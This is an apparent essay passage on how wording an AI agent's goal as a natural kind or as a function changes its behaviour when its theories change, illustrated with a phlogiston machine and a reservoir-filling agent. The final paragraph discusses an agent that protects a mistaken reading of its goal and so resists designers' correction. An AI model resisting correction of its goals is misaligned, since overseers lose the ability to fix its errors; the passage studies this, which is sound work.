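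An AI that abandons a goal can still be dangerous, because it may have other goals. Suppose the designers of a machine built to store phlogiston had also told it to protect its equipment. That second goal would remain after the phlogiston theory collapsed, and with nothing else to do, the machine might devote all its resources to it.

Designers can influence some of these outcomes by choosing between the name of a kind and the name of a function. Suppose a town wants an agent to fill its reservoir. The designers could ask for the same liquid as their river samples, or for something that people in the town can safely drink. If it translates its goal faithfully, an agent with the kind goal will keep supplying H2O however its chemical theory changes, but it might accept water with lead dissolved in it, and it would keep filling the reservoir after everyone had moved away. An agent with the function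 goal would refuse the contaminated water, and would stop when nobody was left to drink.

Both wordings leave gaps where the agent would have to make an arbitrary choice, but in different cases. It is unclear whether a tanker of heavy water belongs to the kind, but it clearly fails the functional description, since nobody should drink it regularly. If a liquid harms people only after thirty years, it is unclear whether they can drink it "safely". Designers could use both descriptions and tell the agent to ask whenever they conflict. The agent is also unlikely to abandon its goal under either wording, because the samples exist whatever theory is true, and people will always need something to drink.

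Neither wording helps if the agent replaces its goal, since it would then be pursuing something else. The designers would have to notice the change and correct it. The finality argument suggests that this could be difficult, because an agent that protects its goal will also protect a mistaken reading of it. If Southan and colleagues are right, a rational agent need not resist correction, and designers could try to build one that lets people change its goal. But such an agent might also be willing to give up a good goal.
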